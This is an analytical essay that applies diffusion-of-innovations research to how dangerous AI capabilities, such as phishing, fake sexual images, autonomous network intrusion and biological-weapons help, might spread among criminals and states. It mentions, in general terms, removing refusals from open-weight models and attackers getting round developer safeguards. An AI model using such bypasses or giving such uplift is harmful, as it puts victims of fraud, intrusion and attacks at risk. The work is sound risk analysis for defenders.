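# What diffusion-of-innovations research predicts about the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

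## What does it mean for a dangerous AI capability to spread?

Diffusion research studies how new tools and practices spread through a population, including who adopts them, how quickly, and what holds others back. Rural sociologists in the American Midwest gave the field its standard form in the 1940s, while trying to explain why farmers took years to plant a better seed. Others have since applied it to antibiotics, contraceptives, household appliances and computers. The same questions arise about artificial intelligence (AI), and are most pressing for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network without human help or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. When a single company's model first has such an ability, very few people can use it. The time everyone else has to prepare depends largely on how many people can use it later, and how soon.

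Most researchers use the sociologist Everett Rogers's definition of diffusion. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the fifth edition of a textbook first published in 1962, treats diffusion as a process of communication with four elements: an innovation, the channels through which people hear of it, time, and a social system whose members decide what to do about it. An innovation is any idea, practice or object that seems new to the people considering it, however old it is. A break-in technique that specialists have used for a decade is an innovation to a gang that learns of it today. Mass media spread awareness quickly, but conversation with people like oneself does more to persuade. Time matters because adoption happens in steps: a person learns that the innovation exists, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then looks for signs that the decision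 was right. The social system may be a village, a profession or an industry. Its norms and personal ties can speed or block diffusion, as can the features of the innovation as potential users see them, which Rogers called its perceived attributes.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

The study that set the pattern for diffusion research appeared in 1943. Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, wanted to know how hybrid corn seed had spread since it reached farmers around 1928. Field trials had shown yield gains of 20 percent or more and better drought resistance, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Ryan assigned a research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction. Rogers reports results for 259 farmers.

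All but two of those farmers had adopted the seed by 1941, but they started slowly. After five years, in 1933, only 10 percent were planting it. Three years later 40 percent were, and then adoption slowed as fewer farmers were left to switch. The first to adopt had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and they made more trips to Des Moines, some 75 miles away. The typical farmer first heard of the seed from a salesman, but farmers most often named neighbours as the source that had persuaded them.

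Farmers took about nine years, on average, to go from first hearing of hybrid seed to deciding to plant it. They usually began with a trial plot of about an acre, then took another three or four years to decide to plant hybrids on all their corn land. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, pointed out that some farmers were ten years or more ahead of others, but still considered hybrid seed a very rapid success by the standards of farming.

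The study has weaknesses that limit how well its findings apply elsewhere. Ryan and Gross relied on farmers' memories of events up to thirteen years earlier, and they never asked which neighbour had influenced whom. The economic historian Richard Sutch also argued in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008) that hybrid corn had no unambiguous economic advantage as late as 1936. He credits the early adoptions to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the most prominent hybrid seed company and still held a stake in it. Drought in the mid-1930s then brought in the later adopters. If that is right, many of the farmers who waited were being sensible, and government promotion and drought caused some of the adoption that Rogers attributes to neighbours. An adoption curve is therefore much weaker evidence of why people adopted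 something than of when they did.

### The S-shaped curve and the five adopter groups

The running total of Iowa adoptions forms a stretched S, as it does for most innovations that catch on. This shape arises if people adopt an innovation mainly because they meet others who already use it. New adoptions in any period then depend on the share who have adopted, F, multiplied by the share who have not, 1 − F. That product is 0.09 at 10 percent adoption, peaks at 0.25 at 50 percent, and falls back to 0.09 at 90 percent. Spread is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to convince. Plotting the same data as new adopters per year gives a bell-shaped curve.

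In the 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers placed the heart of the diffusion process between about 10 percent adoption and 20 or 25 percent. He thought that beyond this range it was probably impossible to stop an innovation, even if someone wanted to. That would be alarming for a dangerous technology, but the evidence for it is thin, because much of the research behind it followed innovations that governments and companies were promoting, such as hybrid corn, which nobody was trying to stop.

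Rogers also used the bell curve to sort adopters into five groups. He divided them at the average date of adoption and at whole standard deviations from it, which measure how widely the dates scatter around the average. The familiar percentages are roughly the areas under any bell curve between those dividing points, so they would be the same for seed corn, telephones or malware if adoption followed a bell curve. Rogers described the division as "only a conceptual device", comparable to splitting a population into upper, middle and lower classes.

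Marketing researchers have tested how well the fixed shares hold up. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, objected that Rogers gave no reason why the groups should be the same size for every product. They took adoption curves for 11 household goods and made the main cuts where each curve itself changed its bend, which on a true bell curve happens exactly one standard deviation either side of the average. The resulting groups varied from product to product:

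| Group | Rogers's share | When they adopt | Range in Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average date | 0.2–2.9% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Between two and one before | 9.5–20.0% |
| Early majority | 34% | Between one before and the average | 29.1–32.1% |
| Late majority | 34% | Between the average and one after | 29.1–32.1% |
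| Laggards | 16% | More than one after | 21.4–23.5% |

The groups are still useful for describing people, but their shares don't predict when adoption will happen. Innovators tend to have the money to absorb a failure and the skill to handle something complicated, while early adopters are the people others ask for an opinion. If 2.5 percent of criminal groups use a certain AI tool, that is no reason to expect the next 13.5 percent to adopt it on schedule, or at all, because the scheme leaves out those who never adopt. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) use Rogers's framework to study cybercriminals in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, and they treat the percentages as indicative only.

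### From seed corn to dangerous capabilities

The word "laggard" reflects an assumption in the older research that everyone ought to adopt an innovation. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003), a critique of American farm advisory work, recounts how Rogers came to acknowledge this "pro-innovation bias" in the field. The assumption is wrong for dangerous capabilities, because adopters who succeed harm other people, and police forces, companies and governments are trying to stop them. These adopters also hide, so researchers can't visit them one by one as Gross visited farmers.

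A capability here means something an AI model can do at a stated level of performance. It is dangerous if someone who means harm could use it to cause serious damage that they otherwise couldn't cause, or could cause only with much more difficulty. Dupont and colleagues distinguish this risk, in which a human supplies the intention, from the risk that an AI system departs from what its designers wanted and from the more speculative risk that superhuman machines take control. What follows covers only malicious use by people. Dangerous capabilities rarely come as separate products. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them, and both may be customers of the same company.

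Who can use a capability depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, involves adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send in their requests. The developer can block requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run it in private and retrain it, including to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

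A downloaded model is only part of what an attacker needs. Rogers divides a technology into the tool and the information people need to use it, and the two can spread at different speeds. Proliferation, meaning growth in the number of actors who hold a dangerous capability, can happen within days of a model's weights being published. Diffusion takes longer because each of those actors still has to decide to use the capability.

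### Three lags

Saying that a dangerous capability "has spread" can therefore mean several things, which are best timed separately. The availability lag is the time from the first model with the capability to a cheap or open-weight model that matches it. The adoption lag runs from then until a given kind of actor, such as an extortion gang, first uses the capability. The effective-use lag runs from that first use until the actor can reliably achieve its aim. All three lags are measured for a fixed capability, such as completing one particular attack. Better models will have appeared in the meantime, but that doesn't reduce the damage the attack does.

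The Iowa farmers show that years can pass between first use and full use. The parallel is loose, though, because the farmers already knew how to grow corn and were deciding how far to trust a new variety, while a gang with an unfamiliar tool may still be learning to make it work.

An invented example, with invented dates, shows how the lags add up:

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
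| 1 March 2027 | A closed-weight frontier model becomes the first to complete a certain network attack unaided | |
| 1 January 2028 | An open-weight model matches it | 10 months (availability lag) |
| 1 July 2028 | An extortion gang first tries the attack on a real company | 6 months (adoption lag) |
| 1 April 2029 | After several failures, the gang breaks in and collects a ransom most times it tries | 9 months (effective-use lag) |

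The total is 25 months. An analyst who looked only at availability would have dated the danger to January 2028, fifteen months before the gang could regularly complete the attack. One who waited for a run of successful attacks would have raised the alarm in April 2029, when the open-weight model had been in circulation for over a year and nobody could withdraw it. The window of control is the period when few enough actors hold a capability that access can still be limited and defences prepared. Its length depends on which of these dates one takes as its end.

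The lags also have different causes. Developers have most influence over the first lag, through the pace of their research, the cost of running their models and their decisions about release. The adoption lag depends more on what attackers believe about the tool and how well their existing methods pay. In the last stage, users often lack complementary assets (things they need besides the tool, such as a safe way to collect a ransom) or tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down). A rule that delays the release of open weights by a year may not affect the other two lags.

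Adding the three figures together assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends, but real attackers may not wait. The gang in the example might have rehearsed on a weaker model during 2027 and so needed three months of practice instead of nine. It might have used a stolen account to reach the closed-weight model before any open one existed, in which case its adoption lag, counted from January 2028, would be negative. The dates would also be different for other attackers, such as an intelligence agency able to steal the original weights or an amateur working alone.

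## How fast have technologies spread in the past, and is AI faster?

The dates in the extortion gang's timeline were invented. Real measurements come mainly from marketing researchers, who track sales of new products within one country, and economists, who compare when major technologies reached different countries. Widespread use has usually taken years or decades, though newer technologies have tended to reach countries sooner. By a rough comparison, people are adopting AI about as fast as households adopted a typical successful product, but across the whole world at once.

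### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the S-shaped curve into an equation that forecasters still use. In his model, people may adopt because of outside influences, such as advertising or news reports, or because other people already have. Without the outside influences, the model couldn't explain how adoption begins, because at the start there is nobody to imitate.

Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) the rate at which new ones are joining them. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, write the model as:

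f(t) / [1 − F(t)] = p + qF(t)

The left side divides new adopters by the people who have yet to adopt, which gives the chance, per year, that someone who hasn't adopted will do so. On the right, p is the part of that chance that comes from outside influence and stays the same however many others have adopted. The imitation part, qF(t), starts at zero and grows with the share of people who have adopted. If p is zero, only imitation remains. If q is smaller than p, there is no S-curve, and sales are highest at launch and fall from there, as they do for blockbuster films, according to *The Bass Model* by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn.

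Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. Their average values, as Kohli and colleagues report them, were 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. A potential buyer therefore starts with a 3 percent chance per year of adopting, which rises to 22 percent once half the market has adopted. Solving the equation for a product that nobody has at launch gives:

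F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)]

With the average values, the curve runs as follows:

| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters who have adopted | Yearly chance that a remaining holdout adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 15.6% |
| 6.2 | 46% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 33.9% |
| 15 | 97% | 39.9% |

New adoptions peak at time ln(q/p)/(p+q), which is 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years. By then 46 percent of the market has adopted, and new adoptions are running at 11 percent of the market per year. The peak comes slightly before the halfway point because outside influence brings some people in early. After the peak, each remaining holdout keeps becoming more likely to adopt, but there are fewer of them, so new adoptions fall.

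Those 6.2 years describe a curve with average coefficients, and real products often took much longer to reach peak sales. Kohli and colleagues studied 32 household products in the United States. The 28 that had passed their sales peak took an average of 19.6 years to reach it after launch, ranging from 2 years for the electric knife to 49 for the dishwasher. The average coefficients for all 32 products, 0.0076 and 0.2759, would put the peak at about 12.7 years. Part of the mismatch arises because the researchers counted from launch but fitted some curves only to later sales. They date the launch of the microwave oven to 1955, for instance, but fitted its curve to sales from 1970 onwards.

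There was usually also a wait before launch, averaging 8.3 years from a product's last patent to its first substantial sales. Inventors often lacked money or distributors, or buyers needed something else first, such as transmission towers for mobile phones. Products that waited longer also tended to take longer to peak. Products launched later reached their peak sooner, but this comparison overstates how quickly recent products peaked, because it leaves out four that had not yet done so. All four were fairly recent electronics, including the personal computer.

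### Forecasts from early data

The Bass model works worst when few people are using a technology, which is when an analyst watching a dangerous capability would want a forecast. Kohli and colleagues call the model "excellent at backcasting" but unreliable until there are several periods, typically years, of sales data. Early sales in a small market that fills quickly can look much like early sales in a large one that fills slowly.

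Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured how estimates from the Bass model change as more data become available by refitting it to twelve innovations. With each 10 percent rise in the number of observed adopters, the estimated market size rose by roughly 5 percent, the estimate of p rose by about 15 percent, and the estimate of q fell by about 10 percent. The estimates still drifted in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right. In conditions typical of marketing work, the method could underestimate both market size and p by 20 percent and overestimate q by 30 percent. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) later found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on which way the adoption curve is skewed.

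If all three of those errors affected a product with average coefficients, the forecaster would put the peak at 5.8 years instead of 6.2, a small difference, but would expect only 80 eventual users for every 100 who would actually adopt. With a hacking tool, defenders would get the date roughly right but underestimate the number of attackers. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the estimates varied even more.

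The historical averages are also biased, because researchers mostly have data on products that succeeded. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on these products will look favourable for anything new, and that little is known about sales of failed innovations. In the model, everyone in the market eventually adopts, so it cannot describe an attack technique that a few criminals try and abandon.

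### Imitation, or just differences between people?

A good fit to the Bass model doesn't prove that adopters imitated each other. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, point out that the equation only requires the chance of adopting to rise with the number of earlier adopters. Word of mouth can have that effect, but so can competition for status, or a product that becomes more useful as more people own it, like the fax machine. People may not even need to talk to each other. Customers at video rental shops could tell from the shelves that DVDs were replacing tapes.

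Other researchers think imitation may explain much less of the curve, and differences between buyers more. For example, a device might cost $1,000 at launch and get $100 cheaper every year, with each person buying it as soon as they can afford it. If a few people can pay $900, most can pay around $500 and a few can pay only $100, sales will start slowly, surge and then tail off. Total sales will follow an S-curve even though no buyer has influenced another. Peres and colleagues note that incomes are usually distributed unevenly, with many modest earners and a few very rich ones, and that this is enough to produce such a curve as prices fall.

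Both accounts can fit the same running total, so the total alone can't settle the dispute. Researchers also need to know who was in contact with whom and when each person adopted. Ryan and Gross did not collect that information in Iowa, which is partly why Sutch could later attribute the same corn adoptions to drought and government promotion.

For dangerous capabilities, the two accounts suggest different warning signs. If imitation drives adoption, one gang's well-publicised success should make others more likely to copy it, and the spread will be slow while successes are rare or secret. If cost or difficulty holds people back, a cheaper or simpler tool could bring in many unconnected attackers at about the same time, with little build-up beforehand. Criminals and spies hide what they do, so the value of q for dishwashers and televisions is a poor guide to how strongly they influence one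 another.

### How long technologies took to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

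The method infers the arrival date from how use grew later, rather than from a record of the first user. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, illustrate it with telephone lines. The growth curves of different countries have much the same shape, but some are further to the right, which means that telephones arrived later, and some are lower, which means that the country used them less for its size even after they arrived. Economists call the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country an adoption lag. This delay includes both the availability lag and the adoption lag of the gang example, so "country lag" is a clearer name.

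Comin and Mestieri estimated how late 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how heavily each country used them. The average lag in arrival was 42 years. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival times but fell further behind in use. Non-Western countries averaged 47 percent of the Western level of use.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies, again in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and clean energy. The average lag came out at 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

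| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with usable estimates | Average country lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 25 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 21 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
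| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 |

The long-run acceleration is probably real, but the latest figures exaggerate it. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 can't show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that haven't yet adopted it are left out. Only 57 percent of country-technology pairs gave estimates that Fink and colleagues considered plausible and precise. For 4G, they measured how many people lived within reach of a network, whether or not they used it, so the two-year figure is closer to measuring availability than adoption. 4G was also an upgrade to an industry that already had masts, customers and billing systems.

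Not all recent technologies have spread quickly. Fink and colleagues date both the mobile phone and the electric vehicle to 1973, using a General Motors prototype for the latter, but electric vehicles took 23 years longer to reach the average country. Considered separately, differences between technologies explained 58 percent of the variation in how long technologies took to reach countries, and differences between countries explained 28 percent.

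Predictions about AI therefore depend heavily on which past technologies are used. Across all the technologies, lags shrank by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention. Extending that trend to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a typical country lag of about eight years, while the trend for technologies invented after 1990 gives about a year and a half. Neither number is a reliable forecast. Software that people reach through an existing internet connection has more in common with 4G than with spindles, but the post-1990 trend is based entirely on three generations of mobile network.

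### Arrival and heavy use

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. It finds that technologies do not follow the logistic curve, the symmetrical S that pure imitation produces, when researchers measure how much people use a technology and not just whether they have it. The share of households with electricity has to level off at 100 percent, but the electricity each household uses can keep growing for decades as people buy more appliances.

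Heavy use is also much less evenly spread than access. Comin and colleagues found that, within a typical technology, countries differed about five times as much in adoption as in income per person. The gaps closed by about 4 percent a year on average, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. Fink and colleagues found that the internet took only six years to reach the average country in their data, but by their estimates developing economies use it only about 44 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Mobile networks are an exception, with 4G at 135 percent, but that figure again measures coverage rather than use.

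These measurements are limited evidence about individual attackers, because they don't show when the first person in a country got hold of a technology or how long any particular group took to learn it. They do show that a technology can be present in a country for decades before most people there use it much, and that an early arrival date is no evidence of skilled use.

Averages across countries also reflect things that may not constrain a criminal. Cars are of little use without roads and petrol stations, and electricity requires power lines, but a hacker in a poor country can rent computers in a rich one. Some attackers will therefore be far ahead of their country's average, while others never adopt the tool. Country lags are more informative about governments, but they still describe whole economies, and an intelligence agency may have equipment years before the country's businesses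 do.

### Ordinary use of AI

AI has spread very fast compared with most of those country lags. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total, or about one in seven people worldwide. Most of the technologies that Fink and colleagues studied took more than a decade to reach the average country, and the internet took about six years.

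The speed is less unusual by the standards of household goods. On the Bass curve with average coefficients, a product reaches about 22 percent of its eventual market in the time OpenAI took to reach 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI would be on that curve if it eventually had 5.5 billion users, roughly two-thirds of the world's population. A smaller eventual market would put it ahead of the average, and a larger one behind. The comparison is rough because the Bass model counts everyone who has ever adopted, while OpenAI's figure leaves out people who tried its products and stopped. AI's reach stands out more than its speed, because products in the marketing studies typically followed such curves in one country at a time, whereas a new AI model can go on sale in most of the world on the same day.

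Business adoption of AI is also close to the average curve. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The average Bass curve gives 23 percent after four years if we assume that adoption began with ChatGPT and that every business will eventually adopt AI. Both assumptions are debatable, since some firms used other kinds of AI long before 2022 and some may never want it. Adoption also varies widely by industry and is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.

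Fewer than a third of US employees who use AI at work use it every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The same gap between having a technology and using it heavily appears in the cross-country data. These surveys don't show whether daily users get better results than occasional ones, so they don't measure the effective-use lag.

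### Would malicious users be slowed down too?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and forecast change over decades. They don't expect progress in AI research to stall, but their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that the effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology.

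Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use software as an example. First, researchers develop a method, in this case the large language model. Companies then build it into products, such as an AI code editor. Next, individuals start using the product to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to the new possibilities, which could mean software tailored to each user. This last stage can require new laws, working practices or management structures, and many people may have to agree to them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the disadvantages of not modernising are clear.

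Their evidence that users learn slowly is weaker. They observe that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, nearly a year after the first one was released. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to thinking mode automatically when a question seemed to need it. A capability can therefore go unused for months, but a developer can remove the obstacle with a single update. Someone who packages AI tools for criminals could do the same for customers who don't know which model to choose or how to instruct it.

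The figures on ordinary use partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow. After four years, most US businesses still don't use AI, and most employees who use it don't do so daily. But not all adoption has been slow, since more than a billion people began using AI without waiting for their employers or governments to reorganise. The argument is strongest for changes that need whole institutions to cooperate, so it applies less to the many kinds of crime that don't.

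Another objection, made in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI isn't similar in kind to earlier technologies just because its effects may arrive gradually at first. That may be right, but it doesn't help predict when the danger will arrive. The more relevant objection is that malicious users don't wait for a regulator's approval, worry about product liability or go through procurement. If those are the main reasons hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, criminals should adopt it much faster.

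The history of diffusion gives reason to doubt that criminals would adopt AI faster just because they don't need approval from a procurement department or a regulator. Iowa farmers didn't need such approval to plant hybrid seed, yet they took about nine years on average to decide to plant it after hearing of it. Families didn't need it to buy dishwashers either, and sales took 49 years to peak. People without rules to follow still have to hear about a new tool, believe it is worth the trouble, pay for it and learn to use it. Criminals also miss out on help that legitimate customers get, such as the engineers OpenAI sends to companies like the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their business.

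The farmers are an imperfect test, though, because they could judge the seed by only one harvest a year. An intruder can try an AI tool against several networks in a day and quickly find out whether it works. A small gang also has few habits to change or departments to reorganise, so much of Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth stage may not apply to it. Their estimate of decades is for transforming an economy, which requires a large share of its firms and workers to change what they do. Serious harm may need no more than the 3.6 percent of eventual adopters who, on the average Bass curve, join within a year.

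How much the objection matters also depends on the attacker. A lone amateur is free of institutional rules but has to learn everything without help. A ransomware gang is almost as free and may already know how to break into networks and collect payment. An intelligence service has skilled staff and money, but it must work within budgets, legal reviews and procurement rules, so it would face some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

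## Which attributes of a capability speed or slow its spread?

Some technologies, such as mobile phones, have spread much faster than others of about the same age, such as electric vehicles. Rogers attributed such differences to how potential users see an innovation. It should spread faster if they think it is better than what they do now, fits their habits and needs, is easy to use, can be tried on a small scale first, and produces results that others can see. On this account, a simple hacking tool that looks difficult will put people off as much as one that is difficult.

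*Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 articles to estimate how strongly each attribute correlates with adoption. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Attribute | How potential users see the innovation | Average correlation with adoption | Range likely to hold 80% of true correlations |
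|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Better than what it replaces | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.69 |
| Compatibility | Consistent with their values, experience and needs | 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.66 |
| Complexity | Hard to understand and use | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.04 |
| Trialability | Open to limited experiment | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.55 |
| Observability | Visible in its results | 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.66 |

### How good is the evidence?

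Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein reviewed 75 articles in 1982 and concluded that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity had the most consistent links with adoption. Few of the articles reported usable statistics. According to Weigel and colleagues, the conclusion rests on 5 correlations for relative advantage, 13 for compatibility and 7 for complexity. Tornatzky and Klein counted the positive and negative correlations, without considering their strength, and calculated how often coin tosses would give such a lopsided result. All five correlations for relative advantage were positive, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. Six of the seven for complexity were negative, which would happen about 6 percent of the time, just missing the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

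Weigel and colleagues had far more data, all of it on information technology such as email, internet banking and online tax returns. They found moderate correlations between the attributes and adoption. Squaring the correlations shows that adoption shares about 18 percent of its variation with relative advantage and 8 percent with complexity. Complexity was also the least dependable attribute. In about a tenth of the studies, people who found the technology harder to use were no less likely to adopt it.

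Studies of organisations may be a better guide to criminal gangs and governments than studies of individuals. Vagnani and Volpe (2017), in *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, combined 165 studies of organisations and also found that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity mattered most. Trialability had the weakest link with adoption. The size of the estimates depended partly on whether researchers had measured actual adoption or only managers' intentions. Weigel and colleagues combined measures of intention and adoption, so their averages don't show how often people who intended to adopt an innovation did so.

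Most of this research measured people's views of an innovation after they had decided whether to adopt it, so those views may be a result of the decision rather than a cause. *Innovation adoption attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014) reviewed work on eight other attributes, including cost, risk and ease of operation (the opposite of complexity). About 90 percent of the 71 studies on ease of operation, and 93 percent of the 29 on cost, measured views after the decision. Someone who has used internet banking for a year will probably call it easy, but that may be because they have had a year's practice. Tornatzky and Klein had recommended measuring perceptions before adoption, but few researchers did so. Researchers in this field, like the marketing researchers, also mostly studied innovations that had caught on.

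A bigger problem for comparing dangerous capabilities is that, for every attribute Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, more than three-quarters of the studies covered a single innovation. A study of mobile payments, for example, compares people who find them easy to use with people who find them hard. It can show who is likely to adopt mobile payments, but not whether simple products spread faster than complicated ones.

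The evidence still supports the limited conclusion that people and organisations are more likely to adopt something if they see a clear advantage in it and it fits what they already do. This is a reasonable guide to which criminals will take up a given AI tool early. It is a weaker basis for ranking capabilities against each other, and it doesn't predict when they will spread. The weak correlation for complexity (−0.28) comes from surveys of people who could nearly all have learned to use email. Complexity could matter much more where difficulty stops almost everyone, as it might in a biology laboratory.

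### Four dangerous capabilities compared

The table below applies the five attributes to four uses of AI. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. The ratings are judgements. They assume the attacker already has a cheap model with the capability, so they concern the adoption lag, not the availability lag.

| | Fraud and phishing text | Fake sexual images | Autonomous network intrusion | Help with biological weapons |
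|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative advantage** | Medium: fluent text in any language, but copied templates already work | High: no need for skill in photo editing | High for unskilled attackers, lower for gangs that can buy stolen passwords | Low for most attackers, who have simpler ways to kill |
| **Compatibility** | High: fraudsters already send messages in bulk | High for people who already harass or blackmail others | High for extortion gangs, low for most other criminals | Low: few violent groups do laboratory work |
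| **Complexity** | Low: the user describes the message | Low if an app does the work | Medium: the model breaks in, but the user must profit from it and stay hidden | High: many steps, much of the work by hand |
| **Trialability** | High: send a small batch and count the replies | High: make one in private and look at it | Medium: practice networks are safe, but real ones may raise an alarm | Low: an attacker can practise some steps but not the attack |
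| **Observability** | Medium: senders see their own results, but rarely each other's | High: the image is the result | Medium: some victims and ransoms become public | Low: the work is secret and successes are rare |

On these ratings, fraud text and fake sexual images should spread first, followed by autonomous intrusion and then help with biological weapons. The ratings don't clearly rank the first two, because generated text fits more easily into an established criminal trade, while generated images are a bigger improvement on the older method. Intrusion is the hardest to place because a more autonomous model leaves less for the user to do. If attackers only had to name a target and a ransom, intrusion might spread almost as easily as phishing text.

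Most people would probably guess the same order without Rogers's theory, and anyone making the ratings today already knows which of these crimes are common. The ratings therefore share the main weakness of the surveys. A fairer test would measure each capability's spread from the date when a cheap or open-weight model first offered it, because models could write a convincing letter long before they could break into a network. Researchers would then estimate what share of the people already pursuing the relevant aim, whether stealing money or killing large numbers of people, had tried the capability within a year of that date. Comparing total users would be misleading because there are far more fraudsters than would-be bioterrorists.

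The prediction would fail if, after a year, the share of network intruders who had adopted autonomous intrusion was larger than the share of fraudsters who had adopted generated text. It would also fail if violent groups without biological training commonly used AI for serious laboratory work while most extortion gangs still ignored autonomous intrusion. A single attempt at a biological weapon would be little evidence either way.

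### What the five attributes leave out

Rogers's attributes describe the tool, but attackers also need complementary assets. A fraudster with perfectly written scam letters still needs bank accounts that can receive stolen money. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work unnoticed. Lacking such assets can stop an attacker even if the AI model itself is cheap, familiar and easy to use. Researchers give money and organisation a much larger role in adoption by armed forces than Rogers did in his account.

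Attackers also risk being caught. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies that defined risk as the chance that a product will perform badly, waste time, or cause financial, social, physical or psychological harm. Most of those studies found that risk had no significant effect on adoption, but they covered products such as mobile payments and online shopping, whose users don't risk prison. Fear of arrest should strongly deter a biologist with a career to lose. It should have less effect on a fraudster whose victims live in another country, and almost none on someone who expects to die in the attack. It may also lead attackers to choose open-weight models, which they can run without a developer seeing their requests.

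Some weapons cannot be tried safely or in part. An Iowa farmer could plant an acre of hybrid corn and wait for the harvest, but nobody can release a contagious disease on a small scale and be sure of containing it. An attacker can rehearse the steps separately but still not know whether they work together, and a failed attack may alert the police while giving the attacker little idea of what went wrong. This difficulty in testing should lengthen the effective-use lag in particular. States are less constrained because they can build secure test sites and continue a programme through repeated failures.

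Developers can also make a capability harder to try. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that the company released in two versions in September. The general-use version, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Such safeguards can slow casual experimenters even if a determined attacker eventually gets round them. They don't affect people who already have an open-weight model with the same capability.

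### Can novices do laboratory biology with AI?

Help with biological weapons ranks last partly because laboratory work is hard, so the ranking would change if AI made that work easy. Models can already supply much of the relevant book knowledge. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. But answering written questions is very different from growing cells in a dish, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much the answers help a beginner. They call the improvement a tool brings "uplift".

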